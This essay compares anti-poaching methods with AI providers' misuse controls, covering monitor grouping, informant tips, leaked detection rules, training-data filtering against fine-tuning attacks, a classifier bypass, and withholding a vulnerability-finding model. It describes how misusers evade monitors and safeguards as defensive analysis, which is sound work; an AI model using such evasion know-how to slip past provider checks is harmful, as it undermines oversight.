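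Grouping similar conversations, as LIZARD groups similar valleys, helps reviewers use one discovery to find others. Suppose a provider sorts its traffic into 1,000 groups of equal size, and all the misuse, which occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, falls into one of them. Once reviewers find a case, they can read more of the same group, where one in ten conversations will be misuse on average. This method has the same weakness as LIZARD, since a determined misuser will try to look like the groups that reviewers consider safe. Reviewers should therefore still choose some conversations completely at random.

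### Game models of AI misuse

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games in AI oversight to divide human and AI reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding but more harmful in medicine. They recommend randomised audits, because even a partial leak of a fixed schedule would show attackers where nobody is checking. Milind Tambe, one of the researchers, also worked on PAWS.

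The proposal uses the mathematics of security games, not rangers' field measurements. It mainly concerns people who corrupt training data and how to test and deploy models safely, although its attackers can include users who exploit lightly monitored areas. Kim and colleagues set out research directions and problems, not results. The problems include how to learn attackers' behaviour from the few available records of jailbreaks and how to give enough weight to rare disasters.

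*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios based on game theory, describes a different game, between two AI companies deciding how strict to be. Each does best if it loosens its safeguards while the other stays strict, because it gains the other's risky but profitable customers, and worst if it is the only strict one. So each has a reason to loosen whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both were strict than if both were loose. A park that is solely responsible for its wildlife doesn't face this prisoner's dilemma in the same form. The scenario is invented, so it shows how such a conflict could arise, not how providers behave.

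No game model of AI misuse appears to have been tested on a provider's real traffic. Yan and colleagues came closest to a comparable test, using six weeks of Vanderbilt's access logs and a public set of 1,000 credit card applications. Their policies did better than simpler ones, but only the alerts were real. They modelled the offenders as knowing the auditor's policy and choosing their best response to it, an assumption that fitted poachers badly.

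A provider could run a more realistic test by choosing at random each week whether to read the most serious flags first or use a mixed policy. It would need to plant the same test cases in both kinds of week, since one policy might find more misuse only because it directs reviewers to where misuse is easier to find. Weekly switching would show which policy catches more, but offenders might take months to notice a change, so measuring their response would require much longer periods under each policy.

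## Tips from outside and leaks from inside

Rangers can also learn where to search from people who live near the forest and hear who has gone into it. But sometimes a member of staff tells poachers where the rangers will be.

### Tip-offs in a tiger reserve

*Safeguarding Sumatran tigers* (Linkie, Martyr and colleagues, 2015) analysed patrol records from Kerinci Seblat National Park in Indonesia. Rangers made 642 foot patrols there between 2000 and 2010 and removed 4,433 snares. They judged that 122 of these were for tigers and the rest for the deer and wild boar that tigers eat.

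The park had about 60 informants. Half were relatives and friends of the rangers, and the rest mixed with hunters and traders and did some minor hunting or gathering themselves. Informants who saw or heard of a suspicious person entering the forest contacted the ranger they knew best, and the rangers checked the report with other contacts before setting out. Rewards were small, such as phone credit. Rangers didn't always pay for unsolicited reports of strangers, so that people would have less reason to invent them.

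To measure the effect of tips, the researchers divided patrol routes into one-kilometre stretches and estimated the chance that rangers would find snares in a stretch that had some. That chance was 48% higher on tip-led patrols than on routine ones in 2009, and 41% higher in 2010. A 48% increase would raise a 50% chance to 74%. Before 2009, the park didn't record which patrols followed tips.

Linkie and colleagues call the effect of tips significant, but their comparison of models supports it only moderately. Models that included tips received 26% of the statistical weight in 2009 and 54% in 2010. The rangers also followed only the tips they believed, so the results don't show how useful an average tip is. Tips may also have led them to stretches with more snares, where finding at least one is easier, though that would be just as useful to a park manager.

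The estimated share of the area with snares fell by 24% over the decade, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that the starting figure was imprecise, because two teams made only 25 patrols in 2000. Linkie and colleagues suggest another reason is that, as the park added teams, patrols expanded into previously unprotected places, where snaring was probably worse. Suppose snaring falls from 60% to 40% of the original area, and rangers then add an equally large area where it is still 60%. The overall figure is 50%, so a drop of a third looks like a drop of a sixth.

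### What tips add, and when they mislead

Search teams in Cambodia tended to find the same easily spotted snares and miss the same hard-to-spot ones. An informant who overhears a hunter in the village can learn about a snare however well it is hidden, so tips should complement a patrol better than a second patrol would. Informants may also know about traders, who never enter the forest. The Sumatran teams helped arrest 30 tiger poachers and traders, some of them outside the forest, although Linkie and colleagues don't say how many arrests began with a tip.

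*Green Security Game with Community Engagement* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes a security game in which a park chooses both its informants and its patrols. The informants' chances combine in the same way as repeated searches, so three informants who each have a 30% chance of reporting a poacher's trip would together report 66% of his trips. If he goes out on half of all days, the chance that he is out falls to about 26% on a day with no tip. Both figures assume that the informants hear about trips independently, so they wouldn't hold for three cousins who share the same gossip. In the simulated games, extra informants helped less once the park had plenty of patrols, and the park did only slightly worse when poachers knew about the informants.

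Huang and colleagues assume that every tip is true. Suppose a poacher is equally likely to be in any of ten valleys and the rangers can visit only one. A random choice is right 10% of the time, so even a source who is right 30% of the time is worth following. But if the source works for the poacher and the rangers always believe him, he can send them to the wrong valley every time. *When to Follow the Tip* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models an informant whose motives the rangers don't know and shows how to calculate the best response to his tips.

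Villagers can also patrol. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in northeast China in which each villager searches the same 2-by-2-km area at least twice a week. In the paper's model, villagers have fixed areas and rangers move around at random, because poachers can easily learn the villagers' routine.

People can use false reports to attack others online. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had sought help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, also described a campaign against a dissident on X. According to OpenAI, the user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident into arguments and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that anyone sent the reports, but X had restricted the dissident's account by late November 2025. An AI provider that banned people based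 on outside reports would invite the same abuse.

### Rhino poaching near ranger camps

*Colluding rhino poachers exploit space–time variation in opportunity and risk* (Kuiper, Olivier and colleagues, 2025) examines 560 incidents between 2011 and 2021 at Sabi Sand, a private reserve beside South Africa's Kruger National Park. These included 104 poached rhinos and 399 places where poachers had crossed the fence. The researchers compared the carcass locations with random points in the reserve, taking account of features such as water, roads and elevation.

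Poaching was more likely close to the reserve's five ranger camps, where there should have been fewer carcasses if the camps deterred poachers. Poachers also tended to enter near camps and gates. Poaching was less likely near tourist lodges and main roads, perhaps because tourists often report suspicious sights to the anti-poaching teams.

Internal investigations, which included polygraph tests, had already found many cases of rangers helping poachers, mainly by telling them where rhinos and patrols were. Kuiper and colleagues think this explains the pattern around the camps, since rangers know most about the area where they spend most of their time. The hotspots also moved. Between August 2019 and October 2021, poachers killed ten rhinos in one area of 58 square kilometres and seven in the remaining 520. Anti-poaching staff suggested that hotspots shift when the reserve identifies corrupt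 rangers at one camp and poachers find helpers at another.

The investigations are stronger evidence of collusion than the map, whose pattern could have other explanations. Rangers might find more carcasses near their camps, but the researchers estimate that rangers find at least 95% of all carcasses within a month. This seems plausible, because rangers should sometimes find missed carcasses later, and they have never found one that looked more than a month old. The reserve might also have built its camps in dangerous places. Kuiper and colleagues reply that the camps stayed put while the hotspots moved, but a camp could still be in an area that is dangerous on average. There are only five camps, so some other feature they share could also explain the pattern.

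### What a leaked patrol plan costs

Suppose a park has ten areas and patrols two of them each day, chosen at random. A poacher has a 20% chance of picking an area with a patrol. If a ranger tells him which two to avoid, the chance is zero, and it stays at zero if the park doubles its patrols. If he has inside information on a share s of his trips, his overall chance of meeting a patrol is

p(1 − s)

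where p is the chance without a leak. With p at 20% and s at 80%, it is 4%. Doubling the patrols raises it to 8%, while halving the leaks raises it to 12%.

The random schedules that security games recommend work even if the poacher knows how often rangers visit each area, but not if an insider tells him where they are going today. But a leaked schedule goes out of date quickly, so the park can recover once it has removed the person leaking it.

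### AI misuse that outsiders noticed

AI providers also depend on outside information. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead on a Cambodian scam group. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, prompted another investigation that OpenAI described in February 2026. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles and posts about African politics. Meta could see Facebook pages that posed as African news outlets, some with administrators in Russia and Ukraine. OpenAI could see that the user entered instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. Meta banned the pages, and OpenAI banned the account.

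In other cases, outsiders had important evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it started the investigation:

- Scammers used ChatGPT to pose as law firms that recovered money for fraud victims. The FBI and at least one of the firms they impersonated have published warnings.
- A group that OpenAI described in October 2025 sent one of its scam text messages to an OpenAI investigator.
- OpenAI connected a set of Chinese-language accounts with hackers whom the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described. The email address behind at least one account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

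In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI found the killer's second account only after his or her name became public.

OpenAI credits an outside lead in one of the seven cases in its February 2026 report and in neither of the two in its June report. At least one in nine cases therefore involved an outside lead, but the true share could be much higher, because OpenAI doesn't say how it first noticed most of the others.

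Providers do find some cases themselves. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

Scam targets could be a large source of tips. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. For every scam operation in its October 2025 report, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT help somebody recognise the scam. If a target pastes in a message that another account generated, matching the message to that account could expose the scammer. However, the target asked for advice and didn't agree to file a report, so a provider should ask permission before using the message to find the scammer.

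Someone still has to read the tips. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. Tips may deserve priority over automated flags even if they take longer to check. If 2% of flags are correct and a tip takes three times as long to check as a flag, reviewers will find more misuse per hour by checking tips, provided more than 6% of the tips are true.

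A provider can also use tips to test its monitors. Suppose outsiders report 50 accounts that turn out to be involved in misuse, and the monitors had already flagged 20 of them. That suggests the monitors catch about 40% of this kind of misuse. Unlike a test built from the provider's own past cases, this one includes misuse that the provider missed. But the test works better for scams, which have victims who complain, than for weapons work, which may have none until a weapon is used.

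### Sharing leads between companies

After disrupting cyber operations, OpenAI passes "relevant indicators" to industry partners. These are typically traces such as email or server addresses, which another company can look for in its own records. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities.

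The law limits what companies can pass on. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing what those messages say, with exceptions for emergencies and for protecting the company's own service. It is unclear how far this covers conversations with a chatbot. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025, protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, provided they remove unrelated personal information. It was not written for romance scams or influence operations. EU law requires a legal basis for sharing personal data and sets tighter limits on data about criminal offences.

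Limits on sharing also protect users who are wrongly banned. They can usually go to another provider, but not if the providers all enforce a shared ban list. At the 46% precision in the earlier example of a two-stage check, more than half the people on such a list would be innocent. It would be safer to share the evidence and let each company check its own records. Even then, if two companies rely on the same email address, they have only one piece of evidence, not two.

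### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

An insider at a provider could reveal what triggers a flag, what score prompts a review, or which accounts are under investigation. No public case appears to show this happening at an AI company. The closest precedent may be a 2023 case that OpenAI mentions in its account of China's covert operations. US prosecutors accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad and recruiting a security engineer from a Western communications company.

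A leaked detection rule could do damage for longer than a leaked patrol plan, because a provider may use the same rule for months. Providers can reduce the risk by limiting who knows the rules and changing them regularly. They can also keep reading some conversations at random, since staff can't leak a selection they don't know in advance.

But secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether the rules are fair or effective. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without publishing a threshold for doing so. A provider can publish a general standard, such as OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk", without revealing what triggers a review. It can also publish how often its reviewers are wrong.

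Whether to publish detection rates is a harder question, because a high rate may deter misusers while a low one may encourage them. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo et al., 2017) compares a defender who hides some of her resources with one who announces her plan, and finds that either can be better, depending on what each side stands to gain and lose. A provider therefore has a legitimate reason to keep a low detection rate secret, as well as a selfish one.

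Independent auditors could examine the rates and the rules in confidence. Each extra person who knows the rules could leak them, but a few auditors would add little risk. If 200 employees know the rules and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. Adding five equally trustworthy auditors would raise it to about 18.5%. If the auditors found that only 50 of those employees needed access, and the provider revoked access for the rest, the risk would fall to about 5%.

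## Lowering the reward instead of raising the risk

Patrols, arrests and bans are meant to make offending riskier. Dehorning a rhino instead lowers R, the reward in Becker's condition. Reserves around South Africa's Kruger National Park have used both approaches for years, so researchers have been able to compare them.

### Eleven reserves and $74 million

*Dehorning reduces rhino poaching* (Kuiper, Haussmann and colleagues, 2025) covers Kruger and ten neighbouring reserves from 2017 to 2023. Poachers killed 1,985 rhinos there over that period, about 6.5% of the population each year. Between 2017 and 2021, the reserves spent about $74 million on protecting rhinos, or roughly $3,120 per rhino per year. They spent most of it on detecting and catching poachers. They had more than 500 anti-poaching rangers in the field at any time, installed 671 cameras and used 47 tracking dogs, which contributed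 to over 700 arrests.

The reserves also gave their staff 5,562 polygraph tests to find anyone helping poachers. They dismissed 129 staff who failed, about one for every 43 tests. A failed polygraph suggests collusion but doesn't prove it, so some of the 129 may have been innocent.

Eight of the reserves dehorned a total of 2,284 rhinos. A vet sedates the rhino, cuts off both horns with a chainsaw, then gives it an antidote. The horns grow back, so the reserves aimed to repeat this about every 18 months. Each operation cost $570, and dehorning used about 1.2% of the $74 million.

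### How the two models work

Kuiper and colleagues' first model estimates that dehorning every rhino in a reserve cuts poaching by about 75% (95% interval 57% to 87%). The model compares the poaching rate in each reserve and quarter with the intensity of 11 measures, including dehorning. It estimates each measure's effect with the others held constant, and allows for reserves and years that had more poaching for unknown reasons. It also shrinks weakly supported effects towards zero, because testing 11 measures at once can make a useless one look effective by luck.

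None of the other ten measures had a clear effect. But all their intervals include some benefit, and Kuiper and colleagues say the study may have had too little statistical power to detect it. Dehorning was easier to assess, because a reserve could go from almost no dehorned rhinos to almost all within two months. Few reserves could change their ranger numbers that quickly. Managers may also have put cameras where they expected the most poaching, which would make them look less effective than they were.

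The second model uses the seven reserves that dehorned nearly all their rhinos within a month or two. In simplified form, it is

poaching = a + bt + cD + dDt

where t is the number of quarters since dehorning (negative beforehand) and D is 0 before dehorning and 1 after. The trend already under way is b, the sudden change at dehorning is c, and any later change in the trend is d. Suppose the poaching rate in the three quarters before dehorning was 12%, 10% and 8%. A simple before-and-after comparison would give dehorning credit for a decline that had already begun. The model instead measures how far the next quarter falls below the 6% that the trend predicts.

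The estimated reduction in this model is 78% (38% to 92%). Two of the reserves dehorned their rhinos in early 2019, two in late 2019 and three in mid-2022, so a single outside event, such as a fall in the price of horn, couldn't explain all the drops. None of the other measures changed abruptly at the same time. The two models share much of their data, so their results aren't independent, but overlapping measures are much less likely to distort the second estimate.

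Kuiper and colleagues estimate that dehorning saved between 70 and 134 rhinos in its first 12 months, at a median cost of $7,133 per rhino saved. But all the reserves that dehorned their rhinos also had rangers, and the researchers think that poachers who faced no risk would probably have kept coming for the stumps. A park therefore can't assume that it could spend 1.2% of its budget on dehorning and cut the rest.

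### Dehorned rhinos that poachers killed anyway

The vet has to leave 5 to 15 cm of horn to avoid damaging the growth plate. Poachers killed at least 111 dehorned rhinos during the study, 107 of them in Kruger in 2022 and 2023. Only 50% to 55% of Kruger's rhinos had been dehorned in the previous 18 months, and poachers killed horned and dehorned rhinos there at similar rates. Gangs from Mozambique can also enter Kruger fairly easily, and may find it harder than South African gangs to move their operations elsewhere.

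Even so, Kruger's overall poaching rate fell from 7.5% to 3.4% after dehorning. Poachers didn't spare the dehorned animals, so if dehorning caused the drop, it may be because they made fewer trips once the average rhino was worth less. Suppose a stump is worth a fifth as much as a full horn and half the rhinos are dehorned. The average rhino is then worth 60% of what it was, which might deter a gang from setting out, but a gang that has already spent all day tracking a rhino has little reason to leave the stump behind.

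The deaths in Kruger make another of the study's figures hard to interpret. Kuiper and colleagues put a horned rhino's risk of being poached at 13% a year and a dehorned rhino's at 0.6%. For 111 deaths to amount to 0.6% a year, the 2,284 dehorned rhinos would have had to be exposed to poaching for an average of about eight years, but the study lasted only seven. The 0.6% is probably an average across reserves that gives Kruger little weight, so it is a poor guide to a dehorned rhino's risk there.

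### Where the poachers went

Kuiper and colleagues warn that dehorning around Kruger may have pushed some poaching to Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, a park in KwaZulu-Natal province whose rhinos still had their horns. The park began dehorning in April 2024. According to Daily Maverick's *Dehorning bears fruit as rhino poaching deaths drop in 2024* (2025), monthly losses fell from 35 in April to fewer than ten a month from May to September. In October, gangs started killing dehorned rhinos, and the province lost 27 that month before an anti-poaching team intercepted the new group.

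The 2023 figures below come from South Africa's Department of Forestry, Fisheries and the Environment, and the later ones come from SAnews' *Poaching declines by 16%* (2026).

| Rhinos poached | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hluhluwe-iMfolozi | 307 | 198 | 63 |
| Kruger | 78 | 88 | 175 |
| Rest of South Africa | 114 | 134 | 114 |
| Total | 499 | 420 | 352 |

Hluhluwe-iMfolozi lost 135 fewer rhinos in 2025 than in 2024, while Kruger lost 87 more. The two parks together lost fewer rhinos than in either 2023 or 2024. If Kruger's whole increase came from poachers who had left Hluhluwe-iMfolozi, displacement cancelled 64% of the improvement since 2024, or 40% of the improvement since 2023.

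The timing fits displacement. Kruger lost 67 rhinos in the first 11 months of 2024 and then 21 in December, soon after Hluhluwe-iMfolozi had finished dehorning. Jeff Cooke, who manages WWF South Africa's rhino conservation unit, thought poachers had probably returned to Kruger. But Hluhluwe-iMfolozi had also added cameras and sensors and polygraphed all its law-enforcement staff, so we can't attribute the whole decline there to dehorning. Kruger's increase might also have local causes, such as regrown horns.

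Helping Rhinos' *Rhino Poaching Across South Africa Decreases by 16% in 2025* reports that some conservationists fear poachers have also turned to private reserves in KwaZulu-Natal. Subtracting Hluhluwe-iMfolozi's losses from the provincial totals leaves 18 rhinos poached elsewhere in the province in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 34 in 2025. The rise in 2024, the year of the dehorning, is consistent with some poachers moving elsewhere, but the number did not rise further in 2025.

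Newer figures are mostly encouraging. *SA's rhinos population rises by nearly 5% in 2025* (Bega, 2026) reports that KwaZulu-Natal lost 29 rhinos in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 67 in the same months of 2025. Kruger's losses fell only from 123 to 114. Poaching for horn stumps may be getting worse, according to evidence from 2024 and 2025 mentioned in the University of Oxford's *Study finds dehorning rhinos drastically reduces poaching* (2025). In allAfrica's *Dehorning Rhinos Tips the Balance Against Poaching*, Kuiper describes dehorning as a short-term measure that gives time to deal with demand for horn, inequality and corruption.

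### Why a smaller reward can beat a bigger risk

Suppose a horn is worth $10,000 to a poacher, who has a 10% chance of being caught. If caught, he loses the horn and pays a $20,000 penalty. Dehorning cuts the reward to $2,000. The table shows his expected gain per trip, first without inside help and then with a ranger who tells him how to avoid patrols on 80% of his trips.

| | No inside help | Inside help on 80% of trips |
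|---|---|---|
| Horned rhinos | $7,000 | $9,400 |
| Horned rhinos, chance of capture doubled | $4,000 | $8,800 |
| Dehorned rhinos | −$200 | $1,560 |

Doubling the chance of capture costs the poacher $3,000 a trip without leaks, but only $600 with them. Dehorning costs him more than $7,000 either way, because a corrupt ranger can't undo it. The ranger could still tell poachers which rhinos the vets had missed, and that information would be valuable in a half-dehorned park like Kruger.

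The last row also shows why dehorning must be combined with enforcement. Poachers have little reason to risk taking the remaining horn stump when patrols work properly, but the stump becomes worth the risk if a ranger leaks patrol plans.

Kuiper and colleagues add a psychological explanation, that people respond more strongly to certain outcomes than to uncertain ones. A poacher is certain to lose out if a rhino has no horn, but he may never be arrested, and if he is, a corrupt official may intervene or the court may grant bail. South Africa's environment minister said in 2025 that many suspects in rhino cases commit further crimes while on bail. Poachers can also see that a rhino has no horn, whereas the two Cambodians arrested in Kenyir hadn't heard that rangers there were catching more people.

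This explanation is plausible, but the study can't test it. Dehorning may have worked better simply because it changed the reward so much, while extra cameras and dogs changed the risk only a little. Dehorning also hurts the organisers, who are seldom arrested but need horns to sell.

Few other animals can lose the part that poachers want. But Kuiper and colleagues mention conservationists in Venezuela who greatly reduced the poaching of parrot chicks by taking them from their nests each evening and returning them in the morning.

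### Leaving hazardous material out of training data

The closest AI equivalent to dehorning is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons.

Their filter first searches for words such as "pathogen" and keeps any document with fewer than two of the listed terms, which is more than 90% of documents. The strictest version discards the rest. A less strict version, which the researchers used only in the final stage of training, uses a small classifier to check the remaining documents, and it kept nearly half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

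O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to weapons work. On the version of the test that is hardest to answer by guessing, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can try to restore the missing knowledge by training it further, much as a horn grows back. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, usually fail within a few hundred steps of this training. The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant material. That attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a well-funded attacker could go much further.

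Filtering failed when the attacker supplied the information. The filtered models answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful material, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who can find the right text can also read it without a model. That limits the extra danger, although a capable model could still help a novice understand the text.

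Those models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer some evidence that filtering will still work on larger models. They filtered out medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering worked better as the models grew, and for the largest it was equivalent to a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine.

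Unlike monitoring, filtering works on open-weight models, and an employee can't undermine it by leaking a provider's detection rules, because the model never learned the dangerous knowledge. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that filtering requires control over the original training. It also can't remove knowledge from models that people have already downloaded, so an attacker may pick an unfiltered one. Kuiper and colleagues have a similar doubt about dehorning, which might have worked partly because poachers could still find horned rhinos elsewhere.

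The evidence for filtering is also weaker. Dehorning researchers counted dead rhinos, while the filtering studies measured what models know and can do. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering reduces misuse.

### Withholding the most dangerous abilities

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports about 50 initial partners. The technology site Techzine reports that Anthropic kept the model from the public because it thought no company had good enough safeguards for a broad release.

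A user whose request is blocked by a classifier may still get what he wants by rephrasing it, but somebody with no access to the model can't. Fable 5 still had the ability to find software flaws, so a user who got past the classifiers could use it, as the researchers at Amazon did.

Insiders can undo this protection, because the withheld model still exists and its approved users have passwords. If each of 50 partners had a 1% chance of letting an attacker in during a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39%. With 200 partners, it would be 87%. Wider access helps more defenders but also gives attackers more ways in. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and offered three tiers of access.

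Withholding one model also achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, withholding Mythos hindered attackers very little. Weaker models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' attack, which gives him some support, but one attack doesn't show that the models are equally good at finding new flaws.

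No provider appears to have published evidence that withholding a model reduced attacks. A fair test would be hard to design because attackers' access to other models was changing at the same time. The case for withholding Mythos Preview therefore depended largely on what defenders did with their head start.

### Fixing what attackers would exploit

A software flaw is worth nothing to an attacker once everyone has installed a fix. Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. As of November 2, Anthropic had 37,966 findings in total, and 7,349 of them appeared in the ledger.

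| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked as fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Only about 4% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers were marked as fixed, and the backlog was growing. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes between early September and early November.

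Checking causes part of the delay. In October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and had people review about 6,000. It has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor ones and nine awaited a verdict, so 24% of the decided cases were real flaws. False alarms can burden unpaid volunteers as well as a provider's reviewers.

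The ledger probably understates how much Glasswing has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders can't easily check them. Some duplicates may also be flaws that somebody else has already fixed.

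VulnCheck has separately traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers could use them. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit similar flaws that nobody fixes.

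Removing one rhino's horn makes that rhino worth less to poachers, even if others still have theirs. But fixing some of the flaws in a computer system may still leave it exposed, because an attacker may need only one to get in. If a system has ten such flaws and an attacker has an independent 30% chance of finding each, he has a 97% chance of finding at least one. Fixing five lowers that chance to 83%, and fixing nine lowers it to 30%.

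Fixing a few flaws does more good if attackers and defenders find the same ones, so the kind of overlap that hampered the Cambodian snare searches would help here. If attackers search with AI models similar to the defenders', defenders who fix the easy flaws first can remove most of what attackers would find. But until maintainers fix the flaws, a list of them is also a guide for attackers, and an insider could leak it.

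### When honest users need the same ability

Dehorning lets a reserve remove most of what poachers want while keeping nearly everything it wants from its rhinos. Visitors can still value a rhino without its horn, and dehorning doesn't appear to do the animals much harm. *Effects of dehorning on population productivity in four Namibia sub-populations* found no significant effect on black rhinos' breeding, calf survival or lifespan, though the sample was small. Kuiper and colleagues note that dehorned rhinos may use their territory differently.

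AI providers often can't do that, because honest users pay for many of the same abilities. Project Glasswing depends on the skill that makes Mythos dangerous. A model that couldn't find flaws would be useless both to attackers and to the people trying to fix them. Rathi and Radford's experiment illustrates the same problem, since a model that knows almost no medicine would disappoint far more patients and doctors than criminals.

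The cost of removing an ability depends on how many people need it. Suppose 2,000 scientists would each pay $50 a month for detailed help with a dangerous type of virus. Removing that help costs them $100,000 a month, which seems worth it if doing so makes a biological attack less likely. If a million programmers would each pay $5 a month for help finding faults in code, removing it costs them $5 million a month, and many faults would go unfixed.

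O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for models that run on the provider's computers. The provider could filter hazardous material out of the training data and keep it in a separate database that only trusted users' sessions can search. Most users would get a model without this knowledge. Vetted scientists could still get help that draws on it, but so could an impostor who passed the vetting.

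None of this helps much with fraud. A scammer mainly needs a model that writes convincing messages, and so does almost everybody else. Banks and other targets can do more to reduce the scammer's reward. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after somebody broke into a customer's email and made fake phone calls. Stopping the payment removes the reward whichever model the scammer used, but the bank has to recognise the fraud first.
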